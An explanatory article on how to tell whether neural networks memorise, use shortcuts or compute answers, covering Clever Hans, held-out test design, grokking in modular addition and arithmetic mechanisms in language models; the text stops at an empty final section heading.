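# Telling memorised answers from computed ones: shortcut learning and held-out evaluation sets

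## Three ways to get an answer right

A trained neural network can get an answer right in three ways. It may have memorised that exact question and its answer. It may rely on what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that usually but not always accompanies the right answer. Or it may compute the answer using steps that would work for any valid question of the same type. A test score only counts right answers, so it often cannot distinguish these cases.

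### Clever Hans

Psychologists had the same difficulty with a horse. By 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans in his Berlin courtyard. Hans tapped out answers to questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely, and in September a commission of thirteen reported that it had found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse that October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English translation of his 1907 German book, gives the results.

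Pfungst tested Hans, a horse, on questions the questioner knew the answer to and on questions nobody present could answer. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials if no person had. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them with the answers known.

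Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of those where he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly obscured this, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse could do well without seeing anybody.

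The cue was posture. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and onlookers who watched Pfungst closely without knowing what to look for never saw it. Finally, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results.

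More public performances could not have shown whether Hans was calculating or following a cue, however many answers he got right, because the cue coincided with the correct answer every time. Comparative psychologists have treated the case as a warning ever since, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) extends the warning to AI systems.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds it examples in batches. Each example pairs an input with the desired output. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The adjustment depends only on the outputs, not on how the network arrives at them.

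Language models are networks trained to predict text. They read and write in tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models, to add three-digit numbers using only twelve tokens: the ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign.

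Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights, and the validation data to choose between versions of the network, for instance when deciding how large to make it or when to stop training. They use the test data for a final measurement. A held-out set consists of questions kept out of training and used only to measure performance. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions.

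Most developers split their examples at random, so the held-out questions share all the statistical patterns of the training questions, including accidental ones. This is a same-distribution test, called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) in the technical literature. In a shifted test, researchers deliberately change something so that a suspected cue no longer goes with the right answer, as Pfungst did in his trials with a questioner who didn't know the answer.

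### Shortcuts and intended solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not been trained on. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker visible on the scan. Since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, recognising the hospital was enough to guess the diagnosis fairly well.

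"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by which tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new test data from the same distribution. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail on test data from a different distribution, while the intended solution passes all three.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have distinguished the shapes, since the moons were smaller.

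Nothing in those pictures shows that shape is the intended solution. Three of the researchers stress this in *Shortcuts*, a version for general readers in The Gradient, noting that position and shape both fit the training set, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn shape. In the original paper's words, which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proposes defining it as any rule that agrees with the true rule on every training input and has a shorter description. To the extent that training favours simple rules, this definition suggests why networks might learn shortcuts. But with very few training examples, a list of the answers can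 be shorter than the general rule, so memorisation would also count as a shortcut. It is useful to distinguish the two because new questions of the same kind as the training questions can reveal a memorised list but not reliance on a cue.

### Three solvers for the same sums

Addition makes the difference easy to calculate. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99. Suppose the training examples happen to include only sums that need no carrying, such as 42 + 37. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less. A sum needs no carrying when the digits in each column add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 × 55 = 3,025 sums. The training data are 2,000 of these, picked at random, and the other 1,025 are a held-out set.

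The first of three solvers is a table of the 2,000 training sums with their answers. The second adds each column separately, writes down only the last digit of each total and never carries. The third does ordinary addition, carrying when needed.

| Solver | 2,000 training sums | 1,025 unseen sums without carrying | All 10,000 two-digit sums | All three-digit sums (000 to 999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
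| Table of training sums | 100% | 0% | 20% | under 1% |
| Column addition without carrying | 100% | 100% | 30% | 17% |
| True addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The held-out set distinguishes the table from the other two solvers, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. Making it ten times as large wouldn't help, because both solvers give the same answers on sums of this kind. Their answers differ only when a column adds up to ten or more. For 47 + 38, the no-carry rule gives 75 instead of 85, and it makes the same kind of error on every sum that needs a carry. It therefore gets 30% of all two-digit sums right. For three-digit sums, a third column must also add up to less than ten, so the share falls to 0.55 cubed, or 17%.

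A rule like this, right within some range and wrong outside it, is a heuristic. Calling it a shortcut assumes that someone wanted true addition. For someone who wanted the columns added without carrying, as some ciphers require, the true adder would have learned the wrong rule.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a shifted test of this sort on real networks. The researchers trained small language models to add two, three or four numbers between 0 and 999, and kept those that scored above 97% on the usual test. They then tested these models on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry, such as 999 + 999. A solver that never carries would get all of these wrong. The models stayed generally accurate, though less so when there were more numbers to add. So they had learned to carry, at least within the sizes they had trained on.

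### What a held-out set can exclude

Any finite test, including a held-out set or a shifted test, rules out only the rival explanations that would have failed it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Whatever sums a tester adds to the list, someone can define another version of quus that agrees with all of them and differs from addition on larger numbers.

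One may object that this argument proves too much, since it applies to every schoolchild. Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its members, and that this practice settles which continuation is right. Barman and colleagues reply that a language model under test has only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases, and no community correcting it.

The puzzle may have no philosophical solution, but a sensible tester would list the plausible rival rules and look for questions on which they give different answers. A rule like quus is more plausible than it sounds. The models in Barman and colleagues' addition experiments were nearly perfect on numbers up to the longest length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often raised the length at which accuracy collapsed but did not prevent the collapse.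 Similarly, Kruthoff's networks got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right after training on three-digit sums alone. When Kruthoff added 100 six-digit sums to the training data, networks came close to perfect on that length.

A model can also give a right answer without following a rule supplied in the question. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 100 sums of five-digit numbers together with a procedure: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, drop the last digits, repeat. The model had to write out every stage. It got 90 sums right, but only 24 of those had every stage right. Some of the other 66 may contain only a copying slip in the written record, so we can't tell from this result how the model found those sums. Still, a score of 90% is poor evidence that the model followed the procedure.

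Other ways of reaching a right answer are harder to list when the questions are in ordinary language. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) find questions in popular benchmarks that a model can answer without any chain of steps. One asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work it out by reasoning. Another asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". A model can choose that option by word association alone. If the test questions are in the training data, which researchers call contamination, even a lookup table can pass.

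A network can also use more than one method, memorising some answers and computing others. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes small language models that learned four-digit addition from examples that included some wrong answers. The models memorised and reproduced the wrong answers, but they also kept the mechanism for adding correctly, which still worked on unseen sums.

Besides choosing better questions, researchers can use baseline guessers and control tasks. A baseline guesser is a simple or deliberately handicapped predictor whose score shows how often a system can be right without solving the task. On the 3,025 sums without carrying, a guesser that always answers 99 is right 3.3% of the time, compared with 1% for one that picks at random from the hundred possible answers. A control task has the same form as the real task but arbitrary labels, so a system can learn it only by memorising.

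An intervention changes a value inside the network to test whether the output changes as a proposed mechanism predicts. Pfungst did the equivalent from outside when he stayed bent until the fourteenth tap. Kruthoff intervened inside a network that added three-digit numbers perfectly. To test whether certain neurons, the network's individual computing units, add the carried one, Kruthoff set about 86 of them to zero. The network then behaved like the no-carry solver, getting every sum without carrying right and every other sum wrong, in each case only because the carried one was missing.

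## Modular addition: a network that memorises first and computes later

A network can also change its method partway through training. Researchers have studied this most closely in small networks that do addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112.

In addition modulo 113, the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17 instead of 130. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to test a network on every one. The network receives each number as a separate symbol without digits, so it can learn that 6 comes after 5 only from the sums.

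### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on a random part of an operation's full answer table and tested them on the rest. In one run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. On unseen pairs it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it came close to perfect only near one million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

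Someone who stopped that run at 10,000 steps and tested the network would have correctly concluded that it had memorised its training pairs, but the test could not have shown how it would change over the next 990,000 steps. Training for longer does not always help. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%. The delay depended on the share of pairs used for training. With 60% or more, the network answered unseen pairs correctly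 almost at once, and with 20% or less it still failed on them after 40,000 epochs.

### The swapped-pair leak

A random split of this table can put 70 + 60 in the training data and 60 + 70 in the test set. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so the test question differs from the training example only in the order of the numbers. A lookup table that stores the training pairs and treats a + b and b + a as the same question would get every such "unseen" pair right without doing any addition.

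For an unseen pair of two different numbers, the chance that the swapped pair is in the training data is 30%. The 113 doubles, such as 5 + 5, have no swapped version and make up 0.9% of all pairs. The table can therefore look up 0.30 × 112/113 = 29.7% of the unseen answers. Guessing on the others adds about 0.6 points, for a total of just over 30%. The chance level is 1 in 113, or 0.9%, so a network could score more than thirty times the chance level on held-out questions without doing any addition. The table's score grows with the training share, to about 50% when half the pairs are in training and 90% when nine-tenths are.

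Splitting by unordered pair fixes this, because both orders of a pair always end up in the same set. The symmetric table then does no better than chance. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) prevents the same problem by keeping only one order of each pair. With numbers from 0 to 36, this leaves 703 pairs, and 70% of them go into training.

Dropping one order of each pair also makes the task harder to learn. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), networks trained on half of such a reduced table, modulo 53, never got above 85% accuracy on the unseen pairs. Some of the shortfall came from having fewer examples. Increasing the modulus to 75, which brings the number of pairs back up, raised accuracy substantially, but not to 100%.

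The leak does not explain the result of Nanda and colleagues, since a symmetric table can score no more than 30% and their network got nearly everything right. It could still have explained part of the rise, if the network had first memorised and then learned to ignore the order. Tan and Huang (2023) checked this in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, using the same kind of network and the same 30% share. They compared its answers to a + b and b + a during training. Even on training pairs, the two answers did not reliably agree until the network grokked. A symmetric table could therefore explain a middling score, but this network did not learn one before it grokked.

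### Adding by rotation

High accuracy on unseen pairs rules out both kinds of table, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

Addition modulo 113 is like turning the hand of a dial with 113 marks. To add 70 and 60, the hand turns 70 marks from the top and then 60 more, passing the top once and stopping at 17. The network uses several such dials, which differ in how far the hand turns for each unit. On dial k, each unit turns it by k/113 of a full circle, an angle of w = 2πk/113. Nanda and colleagues call k, or the corresponding w, a frequency. The calculation has three steps for each dial.

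1. The first layer, which converts symbols into lists of values, gives the position of the hand for each number as two coordinates: cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these and combines the products by the school formulas for the sum of two angles. One is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the other is sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
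3. The last layer computes a score for every possible answer c, namely cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the score is highest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which happens when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from all its dials and gives the answer with the highest total.

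One dial would be enough to get every sum right, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The network in the main experiment used five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for three possible answers to 70 + 60, counting all five dials equally for simplicity.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
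| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Only the right answer, 17, gets a full score on every dial. On dial 14 alone, 25 scores almost as high, but dial 35 puts the two at opposite extremes. Dial 35 does little to rule out 33, but dial 52 lowers its score.

The waves in a network's weights might not affect its answers, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the change in loss. Loss is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1, and 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When they blocked the ten directions (a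 sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the last layer reads the result, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than an even guess.

This is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism, but it comes from small networks and a task with a neat mathematical structure. Language models use less tidy heuristics for ordinary arithmetic. Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, each used its own set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how these frequencies arise in a simple two-layer network. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the best starting combination of size and alignment outgrows the others.

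Other networks may add differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. It handled unseen questions, but its internal values for the digits did not lie on the expected circle. Ootani also cites a 2023 finding by Zhong and colleagues that some trained networks use the rotation method, nicknamed the "clock", while others use a different method called the "pizza". We can't tell from accuracy on unseen pairs which of these a network has learned.

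### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the final scores except the five key frequencies and a constant, which isolates the rotation circuit. A low restricted loss means that this circuit can already do the task alone, even if something else in the network makes the network's answers worse.

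Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, and it measures how well the network does by memorisation alone. A memorised table should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting five of them would barely raise the loss. If the network now relies on rotation for its training answers, the same deletion raises the loss sharply.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
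|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the long middle phase, the usual curves are flat, but the two new measures show the network shifting from looking up its training answers in the table to computing them with the rotation circuit. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only in the last phase, when the rest of the table disappears. The circuit already works before then, but noise from the memorised part overwhelms its output on unseen pairs.

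To compute these measures, researchers need to know the key frequencies, which they learn from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the mechanisms of networks, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues mention the alternative of computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. But this still requires knowing that the network will use frequencies at all. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

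### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why training replaces a table that already gets every training question right. Their explanation is based on weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its loss by increasing the right answers' scores. Larger scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The best compromise is a circuit that produces large scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient.

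A memorising circuit needs more weight for every pair it stores, while a rotation circuit needs the same weight for 2,000 pairs as for 10,000. The memorising circuit is therefore more efficient below some critical amount of data, and the rotation circuit is more efficient above it. Grokking also requires the rotation circuit to be slower to learn, so that the network memorises first and training then gradually shifts weight to the rotation circuit.

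Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of this account, mainly on addition modulo 113.

The first test measured efficiency. To get networks that could only memorise, they used a control task with random answers. To get networks that computed, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the rotation circuit. As predicted, when the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, and the computing networks did not. However, results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the computing ones.

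The second prediction was that grokking should be reversible. The researchers trained networks on the full table, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. Simple forgetting could also lower accuracy, but the efficiency account predicts a sharp threshold. The third prediction was that the final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay, since that strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.

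The last, less firm prediction was that a network near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and get only some of the unseen pairs right. The two circuits are about equally efficient near that size. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% accuracy. The swapped-pair leak can't explain that score, because with so few training pairs a symmetric table would get less than 17%.

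I find the case for this account strong where weight decay is present, but it can't be complete.

In Power and colleagues' run on division, the network grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. Ootani describes a possible reason from *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). Without such restraint, a rounding failure in the step that turns scores into probabilities can prevent grokking, and a more stable version of that step fixes the problem. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the numbers within a range the computer can handle.

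### When the change happens

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026) still described the length of the delay as an unresolved question. Several studies from that year measure what the delay depends on.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The networks had no attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens). Of 356 completed runs, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Doubling the share of pairs in training cut the time to grokking by about three quarters, while doubling the width of the network cut it by only about a sixth. The fitted formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of that time. Kataria also examined weight size in some runs. In all 14 of those with a clear delay between memorisation and grokking, the weights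 were smaller at grokking than at memorisation, typically by more than half, as expected under the efficiency account.

Nearly all networks grokked with a weight decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorised solution is stable below about 1.0. But some networks grokked at 0.1, and the others might have if trained for more than 150,000 steps, so the boundary may only separate fast runs from slow ones. This interpretation also fits better with Varma and colleagues' finding that the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit the network ends up using.

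The swapped-pair leak matters here too. Kataria counts a network as having grokked once it gets more than 95% of the unseen pairs right, and some runs trained on 97% of the pairs. If the split ignored swapped pairs, a lookup table that treats a + b and b + a as the same question would score about 96% on the held-out addition questions. For those runs, passing the threshold does not rule out memorisation.

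Whether a network memorises first also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers could learn division on unseen pairs with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training data. Larger ones memorised first. Song and Ye separately measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and to learn division. Larger networks were faster at both, but the time to memorise fell more steeply with size. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became as fast as learning division.

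Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed network sizes came in almost the same order, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction. Song and Ye used the same measurements to predict that above a modulus of about 168, no network size would grok in every run. They found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

A single run is weak evidence for any of this. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair differed only in the number of processor threads used, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In 49 pairs, one network grokked and the other did not, though the overall rate of grokking barely changed. Three striking effects that Ootani had seen in single runs disappeared when the experiments were repeated with many random starts.

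### Fake grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with weight decay, and all those that learned to answer unseen pairs used some version of the rotation method. On another task, accuracy rose late but the expected circuit did not form.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine two facts. The transformers reuse the same weights in successive layers. To answer where Barack's wife was born, for example, a network should first find "Michelle" and then look up her birthplace. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained the networks on every single fact but kept 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions. To see whether a network found the middle entity, they decoded the values in its intermediate layers into names.

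In an ordinary run, the network mastered the training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right middle entity for unseen combinations, and its answers settled after more than a million steps. He and colleagues then added training questions that used the held-back facts as the second step, but none that used them as the first. Accuracy on unseen combinations again rose late, in a curve that looked like grokking, but this time the network did not reach its answers through the right middle entity. They call this fake grokking.

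The decoding might have missed a middle entity that the network stored in some other form, but a second test gives independent evidence. The researchers taught the networks 2,000 new facts and asked questions that combined them with old ones. The fake grokkers memorised the new facts but could not combine them. The networks with the expected circuit did better, but only when the new fact came first. When it came second, they found the right middle entity but still failed to give the answer.

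## Ordinary arithmetic in language models: neither a table nor an algorithm

General language models learn arithmetic from whatever arithmetic problems occur in their training text. Researchers rarely know which problems those were, so they can't easily set aside unseen ones, as they did for addition modulo 113. They have to look inside a model to find out how it answers 226 − 68.

### The bag of heuristics

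In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They tested the models on the four basic operations with numbers up to 300. These models treat a number of that size as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer at once. Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions.

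The researchers first located the circuit, the part of the network that does the arithmetic. They ran the model on one question, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with its output on another question, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer.

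To check the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the right answer's score, on a scale where 0% is the score with every component averaged out and 100% is the full model's score. The 96% is not the circuit's accuracy, and it was measured only on questions the full model had answered correctly.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high, which left 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each one responds to every pair of numbers. Some respond when an operand (one of the two numbers in the question) or the result lies in a certain range. Others respond to a certain remainder, to certain digits, or to two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern. A match required about 60% overlap between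 the questions that activate a neuron most and those the pattern predicts.

They then switched off all the neurons of one type and compared accuracy on questions that did and did not fit the pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the fitting questions, and generally fell less on the others. In another test, they switched off neurons whose patterns fit the particular question. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

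Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In Pythia it built up gradually during training, and they saw no sign that it had replaced an earlier mechanism, the way one does in grokking. But their analysis began at step 23,000, when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier table of memorised answers.

### One subtraction, rule by rule

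When Llama3-8B is given 226 − 68, one neuron in its first layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then bring this information together. A neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.

This neuron responds to any result in a range of 31 possible answers. The range covers 4,216 different subtractions of numbers up to 300, so the neuron is not an entry in a table of answers, and other neurons have to narrow the answer down. In the table below, the first rule is the one from layer 24, and the other three are invented examples of types the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

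| Rule | 158 (right) | 151 | 168 | 858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 when divided by 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. It would still be the top answer without the remainder rule, but it would tie with 151 without the last-digit rule and with 858 without the range rule. This illustrates why removing one type of neuron lowers accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

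In the real model, the neurons add different amounts, and some fail to respond to questions that fit their pattern. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. The model's mistakes therefore seem to come from matching neurons that add too little or fail to respond, rather than from having too few of them.

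### Competing accounts of addition

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must already receive some information about the result, so describing the neuron as a rule doesn't explain how the network got that information.

The same gap remains in a follow-up by Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of neurons used for all three formats. Sometimes a model solved a calculation as code or as a word problem but failed on the symbols. Copying the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of such additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B, while copying random neurons' values corrected almost none. But the copied values came from a run that had already reached the right answer, so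 they may only have carried that answer across. The result is good evidence that the formats share neurons for producing the answer, but weaker evidence about how those neurons calculate it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a more systematic mechanism for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that these models represent a number by its position along a line and on several dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. The models then add by a version of the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from these dials and lines, the model kept about 75% of its performance. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

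The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that follows the ten-unit dial responds to results with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a digit pattern. The same neuron could therefore count as a separate heuristic in their account and as part of a general method in the other.

There is also evidence that language models work out the size of an answer separately from its exact digits. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that layers of neurons mainly approximate the answer's size, while attention layers mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar division. One feature it found inside a model acts like an entry in an addition table. It responds when one number ends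 in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something closer to school addition for longer numbers. They had the model Qwen3-4B work out 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values. For each digit of the answer, the probes could read the sum of that column and an estimate of the carry from the columns to its right.

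In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the estimated carry into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This rounds down to 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The model has to anticipate the carry because it writes the leftmost digit first. If its estimate is slightly noisy, errors should be most common when the true value is close to a whole number, where a small change alters the carry. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, mostly as digits that were off by one. It supports their account more strongly than the probes alone, because it concerns which sums the model gets wrong.

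Some of the disagreement may come from how models read numbers. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not apply to models that read each digit separately. But in *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan found column sums and carries in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of a model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. Yan's probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

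### When a set of rules computes the answer

Partial rules can combine into an exact method. Suppose a network has 31 rules, one for each possible remainder on division by 7, 11 and 13. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, every number from 0 to 1,000 has a different combination of remainders.

To subtract 68 from 226, the network can subtract their remainders. When divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 5, and 2 − 5 = −3, which is equivalent to a remainder of 4. For division by 11, 6 − 2 = 4, and for division by 13, 5 − 3 = 2. The only whole number up to 1,000 with remainders 4, 4 and 2 is 158. If all 31 rules worked every time, the network would correctly solve every addition and subtraction with an answer in this range, and it would be reasonable to say that it computes the answers.

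A set of heuristic rules, however many it contains, computes the answer within some range if the rules use all the relevant information, respond reliably and together single out the right answer to every valid question. Llama3-8B comes close to meeting these conditions for addition and subtraction up to 300. GPT-J and Pythia have the same kinds of neurons, but in Nikankin and colleagues' tests they got only 23% and 30% of additions right.

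A set of rules that works perfectly within the range may be useless outside it. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 15,800, and the 31 remainder rules cannot distinguish 158 from 1,159. School addition, by contrast, handles longer numbers by repeating the same step in more columns.

### Several steps without written working

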